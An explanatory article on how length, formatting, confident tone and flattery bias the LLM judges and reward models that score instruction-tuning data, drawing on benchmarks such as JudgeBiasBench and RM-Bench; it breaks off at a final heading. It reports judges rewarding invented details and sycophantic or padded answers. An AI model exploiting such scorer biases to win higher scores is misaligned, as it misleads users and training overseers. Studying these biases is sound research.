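# Length and style bias in quality scores for instruction-tuning data

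## How is the quality of instruction-tuning data scored?

Instruction tuning trains a language model, which at first only continues text, to answer requests. Each training example pairs an instruction (a question or task) with a response for the model to imitate. Datasets range from a thousand pairs to tens of millions, and many of the responses are wrong, irrelevant or empty. Developers therefore score the pairs for quality and favor those with high scores. They often use another language model as the scorer because human graders are slow and expensive.

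Length bias is a change in a quality score caused by the length of a response when its substance stays the same. Style bias is the same kind of change caused by formatting, tone or wording, such as lists, bold type or a confident manner. Either bias can shape the finished assistant, because the assistant learns to imitate the responses selected by score.

### Scores as weights in training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y gives p(y | x), the probability of the whole response to instruction x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model so that this probability rises for the responses in the dataset. In the conventional form, which *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) sets out, only response tokens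 count toward the loss, the quantity that training drives down. The model reads the instruction but earns nothing for predicting it. With a weight wᵢ on each pair, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A pair with a larger weight has more influence on the model. Plain SFT sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets each weight to 0 or 1, so a rejected pair drops out of the sum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes removing bad responses as SFT weighted by a reward, where discarded responses get weight 0.

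Weights can also be fractions. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) trained a Polish model on more than 20 million instructions and gave each pair a weight above 0 and at most 1, so that weaker examples still contributed without dominating. The scheme dates from *Bielik 7B v0.1* (2024), where the best pairs have weight 1. *Task--Specificity Score* (2026) uses its score either to filter examples under a token budget or to set weights of exp(λ × score), where λ controls how steeply the weight rises. Bias in the score affects weighting and filtering differently. With λ at 1, a response that gains half a point from padding counts about 1.65 times as much. Under a filter, the same half point matters only if it lifts the response over the threshold.

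Response length affects this formula even before any scorer is used. The logarithm of p(y | x) is a sum with one term per response token, so at equal weight a 500-token response contributes ten times as many terms as a 50-token one. Dividing each response's sum by its token count would correct this imbalance.

### Grades, comparisons and reward models

A pointwise score is a grade for one response on its own. The grader may be a judge, the usual name for a language model prompted to grade a response or to choose between two. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers of this Korean model used a judge to grade each non-reasoning example for helpfulness and safety, then dropped the examples with low scores. For reasoning examples, they also checked whether software could verify the final answer, which tone and layout have little effect on.

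Quality can also be scored with a formula. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses total response length as a baseline score and calls it an intuitive proxy for quality. A less obvious formula, in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2024), divides how poorly the model predicts the response when it sees the instruction by how poorly it predicts the response without the instruction.

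In a pairwise comparison, a judge or a person sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model's responses win. Judges tend to favor one position over the other, so *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if its model won twice, or won once and drew once. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In the paper's human study, three people compared 160 pairs of responses, with 63 wins for the AlpaGasus model, 64 ties and 33 losses. That is a win rate of 39% if a tie counts for nothing, 59% if it counts as half a win, and 66% if ties are excluded.

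Pairwise comparisons rank responses to a single instruction. Someone choosing training data has to rank responses to thousands of different instructions, and needs a number for each. A reward model supplies one: it is a model that learns from preference data to give a response a single score, r(x, y). The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

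P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts r until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people or judges made. If they tended to choose long answers, the score will also favor long answers.

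The formula uses only score differences between responses to the same instruction. Adding five points to the score of every response to one instruction changes no probabilities, so training doesn't determine how the score of a good poem should compare with the score of a good proof. Data filters compare scores across instructions anyway. *The Harder The Better* (2025), for example, first screens its whole SFT dataset with a reward model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also points out that reward models aren't trained to recognize when several different responses are equally good. If responses equal in substance get different scores, the difference must come from something else.

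### How AlpaGasus, DEITA and LIMA chose their examples

Most later work on data quality refers to a few projects from 2023. The models they used have long been replaced, but their procedures are still in use.

The data being scored was often Alpaca, a dataset from Stanford University. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's 52,002 examples using self-instruct, a method in which a model writes both the instructions and the responses. Some examples were plainly useless, such as a request for a company logo whose response is a marker meaning "no output".

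Chen and colleagues created AlpaGasus by filtering the Alpaca dataset with a language model as the judge. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each example's instruction, input (if any) and response, and asked it to rate the response for accuracy from 0 to 5. The judge had to give the score before its explanation, so the score could not draw on that reasoning. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the original dataset. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this subset took 14 minutes, compared with 80 for all of Alpaca. On each of four test sets, GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the resulting model to one trained on the full dataset.

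The grades came in half-point steps, which is coarse for selecting data. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples. About 30,000 of these, more than half the dataset, scored exactly 4.0 and so missed the threshold by half a point. A bias of half a point would have been enough to substantially change which examples were selected.

The graded examples that Chen and colleagues printed give mixed evidence on whether GPT-3.5-Turbo had a length bias. "Good luck", as the translation of a French phrase, got 5.0. A one-line definition of a bicameral legislature, from a human-written dataset called Dolly, got only 4.0, with a comment that it was accurate, concise and clear but could include additional information or examples. That deduction is hard to justify under an accuracy criterion. Yet a long explanation of why the sky is blue got 4.5, with a comment that it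 could have been more concise. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca had a grade of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold, although training on them worked well.

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEITA, a method that tries to draw finer distinctions between examples, because a judge grading them one at a time gives most of them similar, high scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each response five times, asking for more helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together in one prompt. They trained a small LLaMA model to predict these scores, so that it could score any amount of data with little compute. They trained a separate complexity scorer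 by applying the same procedure to instructions. DEITA multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool from highest to lowest, and skips examples too similar to those already chosen. It selected 6,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000.

The quality scorer inherits any flaws in the rewriting step. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement. The original response names a title in 28 words and scores 2. Successive rewrites add that the book offers valuable insights, is an excellent resource and is a must-read, and the scores rise to 3, 4 and 5. The last version runs to about 120 words but still contributes little beyond the title. When the four versions were graded one at a time, each scored 4.5. Liu and colleagues present the example as evidence that their method detects subtle differences in quality, but it fits at least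 as well with a scorer learning to reward padding. This is only one example, and the rewrites also change the title slightly. Still, the design encourages this problem because a forced ranking of near-identical answers has to be based on some difference between them, and length was the most visible difference here.

Only part of LIMA, the field's best-known example of careful curation, was chosen by hand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, assembled 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the responses themselves, hand-picked 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, and lightly edited 50 tasks from an existing collection. Another 200 are articles from the how-to site wikiHow, averaging about 1,800 tokens each. They selected the remaining 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by automatic rules, taking the top answer if it had a vote score of at least 10 and discarding answers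 that were written in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. The minimum length may well be sensible for Stack Exchange, but it makes LIMA's quality hard to separate from its length.

These scorers are still standard points of comparison. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) runs both DEITA and the AlpaGasus procedure, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for AlpaGasus. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) lists DEITA's quality scorer among current methods, along with a classifier trained on pairwise preferences.

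### When a length effect is a bias

Higher scores for longer responses do not prove length bias, because the longer answers may say more. Many rubrics include detail as a criterion. Chen and colleagues, for example, prompted GPT-4 to consider the level of detail along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy when comparing responses, so a judge that preferred the fuller answer was following instructions. Low scores for long responses do not rule out length bias either. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave Alpaca's longest responses low grades, but those responses may have been worse in other respects and might have scored even lower at half the length.

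Finding a bias requires changing one feature of a response while keeping its substance fixed. Two versions that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature form a counterfactual pair. For example, both versions could answer the instruction "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?"

| Version | Response | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nitrogen, at about 78% by volume. | |
| Padded | You asked which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. The answer to that question is nitrogen. Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the atmosphere by volume, and so it is the gas that makes up most of it. | Length |
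| List | • **Gas:** nitrogen<br>• **Share:** about 78% by volume | Formatting |
| Confident | Without any doubt, nitrogen, at about 78% by volume. | Tone |
| Fuller | Nitrogen, at about 78% by volume. Oxygen makes up about 21% and argon just under 1%. | Substance and length |

A scorer has a length bias if, on average over many pairs, it scores the padded version higher than the original (favoring length) or lower (penalizing it). In pairwise comparisons, it has a length bias if the padded version wins more or less than half the time, with both orders tried and ties split. A higher score for the fuller version is not evidence for or against a length bias, because that version is both longer and more informative.

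Clean pairs are harder to write than this example suggests. Changing "about 78%" to "exactly 78%" would make the answer sound more confident but also make it false. A language model asked to lengthen an answer will often add new claims. Formatting is difficult for a different reason, because it can make an answer more useful. A numbered list can make a ten-step repair easier to follow, though it doesn't help with a single fact. The resulting rise in score is still a style bias under the definition used here, whether or not a developer should want it.

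Comparisons between whole models are much further from this standard. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked math problems, then tested both on school math. The LIMA-trained model got many answers wrong, but GPT-4o still gave it the higher win rate. This is strong evidence that a higher win rate can occur without more correct answers. But the two models' answers differed in length, layout, tone and reasoning all at once, so the comparison does not show which differences influenced GPT-4o.

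Researchers can test a quality metric without rewriting responses by removing some examples and checking whether the metric is still useful. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) did this for two metrics: how closely a response matches its prompt in meaning, and how long it is relative to the prompt. On FLAN, a large mixture of language tasks, examples with middling match scores trained the model best, which would be surprising if a close match were what made examples useful. About half of the responses that were longest relative to their prompts were in that middle group. Removing them eliminated the group's advantage, while removing the best-matched examples barely affected the results for relative length. The experiments used a single random seed and models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and they tested which examples are useful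 for training, not whether a scorer is biased. Unlike rewriting, removing examples also changes the kind of task along with the length, because prompts that call for relatively long answers set different tasks from prompts that call for a single letter.

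## Do judges and reward models favor long, formatted and confident answers?

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran the best-known early test of padding. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original one. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer. GPT-4 failed in fewer than 10% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed in more than 90%. The sample is small and a repeated list is obvious padding, so passing is only weak evidence that a judge resists padding in general. Later tests with subtler padding also find that the size of a length bias, and even its direction, depends on the judge.

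### Length or content?

Padded versions take work to write, so researchers often measure length bias on existing pairs of answers for which people have already picked the better one. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use this definition:

length bias = (accuracy when the better answer is longer) − (accuracy when the better answer is shorter)

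A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 points, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores −100. A perfect judge and one that picks at random both score 0, so the score is only meaningful alongside the judge's overall accuracy.

The measure also can't separate length from content. Zou and colleagues tried to separate the two for judges that compare answers to questions about images. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They then compared each judge's accuracy when people had preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when people had preferred the less informative one.

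With GPT-4o as the judge, the informativeness gap was 59 points on one benchmark. Given the benchmark's mix of cases, that works out to about 85% accuracy when the more informative answer was better and 26% when it was not. The informativeness gap was larger than the length gap for every judge on both benchmarks. Equalizing the lengths of the answers reduced GPT-4o's informativeness gap to about 45 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 41 to 34, so length accounts for some of the effect but not most of it.

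The prompt asked for depth and detail, but the judges rewarded detail without checking it. In one example, which asks for the name of a park, one answer correctly explains that the picture doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark by only one point.

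These numbers may not carry over directly to text, since judges may neglect pictures more than they neglect words. GPT-4o also supplied the informativeness labels, so its own gap as a judge could partly reflect agreement with itself, though other models had gaps of similar size. Still, the result matters for anyone who plans to fix a length effect by trimming answers to equal length, because a scorer that rewards the appearance of content will keep doing so after the trimming.

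### Bold type, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate, because software or a model can remove it from an answer without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected seven chat models' answers to real users' prompts. For each of six features, they made 200 counterfactual pairs by taking answers that had the feature and removing it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scorer chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move an unbiased scorer's result about 7 points either way from 50.

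| Scorer | Type | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Judge fine-tuned for the job | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model trained to compare two answers | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
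| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model with several criteria | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Chat model used as a reward model | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored all six features. Answers with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure", won almost nine times in ten, though the opening carries no information. Links are a less clear test of style bias because a link can be useful to the reader.

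The reward models differ in which style features they favor. All but Zephyr strongly favored bold type, but FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report less format bias in ArmoRM, which combines scores for several attributes of an answer. That is right for lists and emojis, but ArmoRM chose versions with exclamation marks, links or affirmative openings far less than half the time, which is also a style bias under the definition used here. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr as biased only on exclamation marks and links, but it also rejected the affirmative opening in about four out of five cases.

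They also compared the preferred and rejected answers in four existing preference datasets. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares other models' answers with GPT-4's own, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239, a difference of 36%. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 also did the labeling, the averages were 198 and 175, a difference of 13%. The differences in formatting were smaller in UltraFeedback as well. (In votes from human users of a chatbot comparison site, preferred answers were 20% longer, and a mixed collection of 700,000 pairs had about the same difference.)

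Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's bias is weaker because of how its answers were graded. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score determined which answer was preferred. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave one overall verdict. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and answers from different models, and better models may write longer answers.

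Another result in the same paper seems to weaken the explanation. The baseline reward model for a later experiment, trained on about 72,000 UltraFeedback pairs with no attempt to remove any bias, chose bold type 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. It was trained from a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold and lists in its own answers, which may have contributed. Either way, the reward model had a strong formatting bias even though the bias in its training labels was mild.

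### When the worse answer looks better

The comparisons so far are between answers of equal substance. A preference for bold type would be fairly harmless if it only broke ties, so the important question is how often judges and reward models prefer a worse answer because of its style.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), one of the first studies of this question, found that graders sometimes rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is worrying when graders score training data, where a false answer is presumably worse than an accurate one that is badly written.

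Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's preference between two answers. In the first, the question is how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred answer B until answer A had bold type. But both answers gave the correct length, about 148.51 meters, and B's supposed advantage was more formal notation, so they differed mainly in presentation. The second example is a better illustration because the answers differed in substance. On the question of what the last word at the end of the world will be, GPT-4 switched to the answer with less historical and cultural depth once that answer had bold type and lists. Two examples can't establish how often such reversals happen.

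RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), measures how much style affects reward models' judgments. Each item has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both written by GPT-4o so that differences between writers can't reveal which is wrong. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine matchups. In the easy ones the correct answer has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. On the hard matchups, leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

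A newer benchmark extends the idea to judges and to more kinds of style. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs for which people had chosen the better answer. The result, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases. For seven of them, including length, attractive formatting and assertive tone, they had Gemini-2.0-Flash remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. The other five concern such things as the order of the answers or a stated gender. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong after the change:

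| Scorer | Type | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Judge | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | Judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | Judge fine-tuned for the job | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Judge fine-tuned for the job | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
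| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |

Judges and reward models vary widely in how much these biases affect them, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to the effect. The two reward models at the bottom of the table were equally accurate on the original pairs, at about 83%, but across all the biases tested, one lost 23% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 11%. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger and cleaner preference data behind the Skywork model. Small judges fine-tuned for grading did worse than large general ones, which is a problem for data selection, where developers have millions of examples to grade and a strong incentive to use small models.

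These percentages can overstate the bias, because any rewriting changes the verdict on a few close calls for unrelated reasons, and the measure counts only the changes for the worse. Across every bias it was tested on, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The more robust Skywork model changed 288 from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.5 points that chance could explain. The percentages could also understate the bias, because the benchmark probably leaves out some of the most misleading pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged each pair again after the rewriting, and the benchmark kept only those where its verdict still matched the human choice, including 291 of the 500 pairs for length. This filter removes pairs whose substance changed by accident, but it will also remove pairs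 that Gemini misjudged because of their style.

### Confidence and hedging

Researchers have studied confidence less than length or layout. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached stated confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to favor high scores whether or not the answers justified them. Training a model against such a reward encourages it to state high confidence.

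*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases expressing certainty or doubt to existing answers. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, changed verdicts in response. They marked down answers with either kind of phrase, but marked down doubt more heavily, so an answer that just states the fact would do best.

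JudgeBiasBench tests the effect of confident tone by making the better answer sound less sure and the worse one more sure. It suggests that strong scorers are now fairly resistant. Among the stronger models in the table, confident tone overturned between 6% and 12% of correct verdicts, and for each model it overturned fewer than length did. Prometheus was far less resistant, as confident tone overturned over two thirds of its correct verdicts, more than length did.

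All of these experiments are harder to interpret than the padding tests because appropriate hedging is part of what makes an answer accurate. A hedge improves an answer about next year's election result but makes one about the boiling point of water slightly worse, so it is correct to penalize hedging in the second case. A preference for confidence would count clearly against a scorer if it appeared among answers that are wrong or can't be known, and an average over all kinds of question can hide that preference.

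### Padding now costs points

By 2026, the best judges' bias on padding had reversed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024, five from 2026 and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models are a new kind of scorer that returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single step instead of writing out a verdict.

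Lukassen and colleagues' tests come from CALM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues (2025) that covers twelve biases of judges. CALM takes a pair of answers, one known to be better, changes a single cue, and records whether the verdict stays the same. In the length test, both answers reach the correct result, but the better one is clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo then pads the worse answer with redundant sentences. Lukassen and colleagues noticed that this test can't reveal a bias against padding, because padding the worse answer only makes a judge with that bias look more accurate. They therefore padded the better answers too.

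| Judge | Correct verdicts before padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 99% | 99% | 94% |

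GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding wherever it appeared. All five 2026 judges penalized it, though CALM's original test alone would have made them seem almost unaffected. Most of the eight typed decision models also penalized padding, but less strongly, and one, Clef Flash, still rewarded it.

To separate bias from inconsistency, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed between the two runs. They counted the remaining changes as bias only if they were confident that these exceeded 5 verdicts in 100. When the better answer was padded, all five newer judges exceeded that threshold, with 10 to 19 changed verdicts per 100.

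It is debatable whether to call this a bias. The padded answers lost no true content, so by the definition used here it is a length bias in favor of short answers. But the better answers differed mainly in being clearer, and redundant sentences make an answer less clear. The padding also changes the tone. In one example, about the price of a pen, the padded version adds that something is interesting and that one can firmly conclude the result, which a reader might reasonably mark down.

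The instruction to ignore length, which every judge received, could also have contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo received it too and still favored longer answers. Newer judges may overcorrect in response to it, but the experiment can't show whether they do because it didn't include a version without the instruction.

Emotional tone had a far larger effect than padding. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with the same conclusion and about the same length, the median 2026 judge went from choosing it 97% of the time to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer this way changed almost nothing, so the judges were penalizing the tone. The penalty may have been justified, since one angry rewrite of a math solution opens with a question to the user about whether this really has to be spelled out. As with padding, both answers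 were correct, so judges that avoided the tone chose a somewhat less clear answer but not a false one.

### Scorers with no length bias, or the opposite one

Length seems to have no effect on the choices of at least one scorer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, had four open models compare over 12,000 pairs of answers to scientific questions, each pair in both orders. They then estimated the effect of length with a statistical model that held other things constant, including how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. The chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge, by 11 with Gemma3-27B and by 9 with Qwen3-30B. With Skywork-Critic-70B it changed by −0.04 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points either way.

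Skywork-Critic is also the only one of the four that its developers trained specifically to evaluate answers, and Hou and colleagues suggest that as the reason. Such training doesn't always help, since other fine-tuned judges did poorly on JudgeBiasBench. The estimate is also a correlation, and its adjustment for content, which is based on overlap in meaning, will miss differences in quality. A judge that doesn't favor length can still favor a particular style. The smaller Skywork critic in the formatting audit, from the same series, chose the answer with bold type in 99% of pairs and the answer with lists in 89%.

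Hou and colleagues reran their judges with an added instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, and at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

In machine translation, automatic metrics give longer texts lower scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied six metrics that score a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. Two are models trained on human ratings, and the other four are language models that list errors and subtract points for each. The researchers took documents that professionals had translated and corrected, and scored the first segment, then the first two together, and so on up to five. The added text was free of errors, so the score should have stayed level, but it fell for every metric in all ten languages. The drop from one segment to five ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100, in a scheme that subtracts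 4 points for a minor error.

In this result, the source text grew along with the translation, so it isn't simply the reverse of the bias in chat judges. To hold the source fixed, Zhang, Xu and colleagues paired a shorter and a longer translation of the same passage, and kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had both rated equal in quality. Metrics trained on human ratings mostly favored the shorter version, with preferences between 50% and 60% depending on the metric and the direction of translation. Judges based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were close to neutral. Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred the longer version in about 59% of the pairs translated from English and 58% of those translated into English.

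The penalty that one of the trained metrics, MetricX-24, gives long passages was traced to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. The metric had learned to associate length with errors. A reward model would learn to favor long answers in the same way if the preferred answers in its training data tended to be long.

### Grading one answer or comparing two

Scoring training data mostly requires pointwise scores, but most of the evidence on judges comes from pairwise comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, did not test judges that grade single answers. The evidence on whether length and style affect both kinds of scoring equally is therefore still largely indirect.

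JudgeBiasBench compares judges that choose between two answers with reward models that score each answer separately. In its length test, the judges lost between 11% and 74% of their correct verdicts and the reward models between 12% and 38%. The least affected models of each type were nearly equal, so scoring answers separately does not in itself protect against length bias. The formatting audit allows a closer comparison, between two Llama 3 models of the same size. The model trained to compare answers chose the answer with a list in 93.5% of pairs, and the model that scores them separately did so in 68.5%, though the two were almost equal on bold type. They may also differ in their training data, so the gap on lists can't be attributed to the scoring method.

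A pairwise result also shows how consistently a scorer favors a feature, not how strongly. If a reward model gave every bold answer an extra hundredth of a point, the bold version would win 100% of counterfactual pairs, but a filter with a score threshold would keep almost the same answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report the size of the effect for some reward models. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the better answer's average lead over the worse one shrank from 4.36 points to 4.01 after the changes, across the nine biases that apply to reward models. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.35-point lead gives one of two otherwise equal answers a 59% chance of being preferred, which is a modest effect, though enough to decide many close cases.

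Grades can also hide a bias that a comparison would reveal, as with the DEITA rewrites that all got 4.5 when graded individually. A small preference doesn't change a half-point grade unless the answer is close to the cutoff between two grades, but it does change a finer score. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, and in about a fifth of the cases where a typed decision model kept its verdict, its probability for that answer still moved by more than 0.10. These shifts would affect a training weight based on the probability, though a developer who records only the winner wouldn't see them.

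In both experiments of the translation study, the metrics scored each translation separately. Even so, the judges based on Llama and Qwen marked down longer passages when the source text grew, but were neutral between a short and a long translation of the same passage. The measured length bias therefore also depends on which texts the developer compares. A scorer's length bias between two answers to one instruction is a weak guide to how it will rank a long answer to one instruction against a short answer to another, which is the ranking that a data filter uses.

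## Do people share these preferences?

A developer who wants people to like an assistant may not mind a scorer that favors long, well-structured answers, as long as people favor them too. One view is that people do, because longer answers often explain more and lists are easy to scan, so a scorer that learned from human choices is right to reward both. The opposing view is that people like these features only mildly, or only in some situations, and that scorers exaggerate the preference.

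Ordinary preference data can't show which of these views is right. In the datasets that the formatting audit examined, both people and GPT-4 preferred answers that were longer on average than the ones they rejected. But the longer answers may also have been better, which is why Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, uses a regression to adjust for style. According to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a gap between human and LLM judgments can reflect a bias of the model, a bias of the people, or a difference that is neither good nor bad.

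### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same counterfactual pairs to people and to scorers. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

When a model lengthens an answer, it also rewords it, so comparing the longer version with the original would mix two changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

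For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Most questions were short and came from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, the questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four features, but the authors judged those for vagueness because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. The authors knew what the study was about, so the vagueness result deserves less weight.

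Two measures summarize the results. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the scorer picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A scorer can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if a scorer and the human majority each pick the flattering answer in half of the pairs, their skews are identical, but they might agree on every pair or on none.

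Averaged over the five features, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The features differ a lot, though:

- **Length.** The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. This goes beyond exaggerating a mild human preference, because people leaned the other way.
- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. The reward models were close to neutral here. They disagreed with people because people disliked jargon.
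- **Structure.** The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. They disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.
- **Sycophancy.** People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

The result for structure is the best evidence that people share these preferences. However, the low disagreement rate is weak evidence that people and reward models prefer structure in the same pairs. If each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on only about 19% of pairs.

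Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet as judges. The models differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose the flattering answer between 75% and 85% of the time.

### Where the gap could come from

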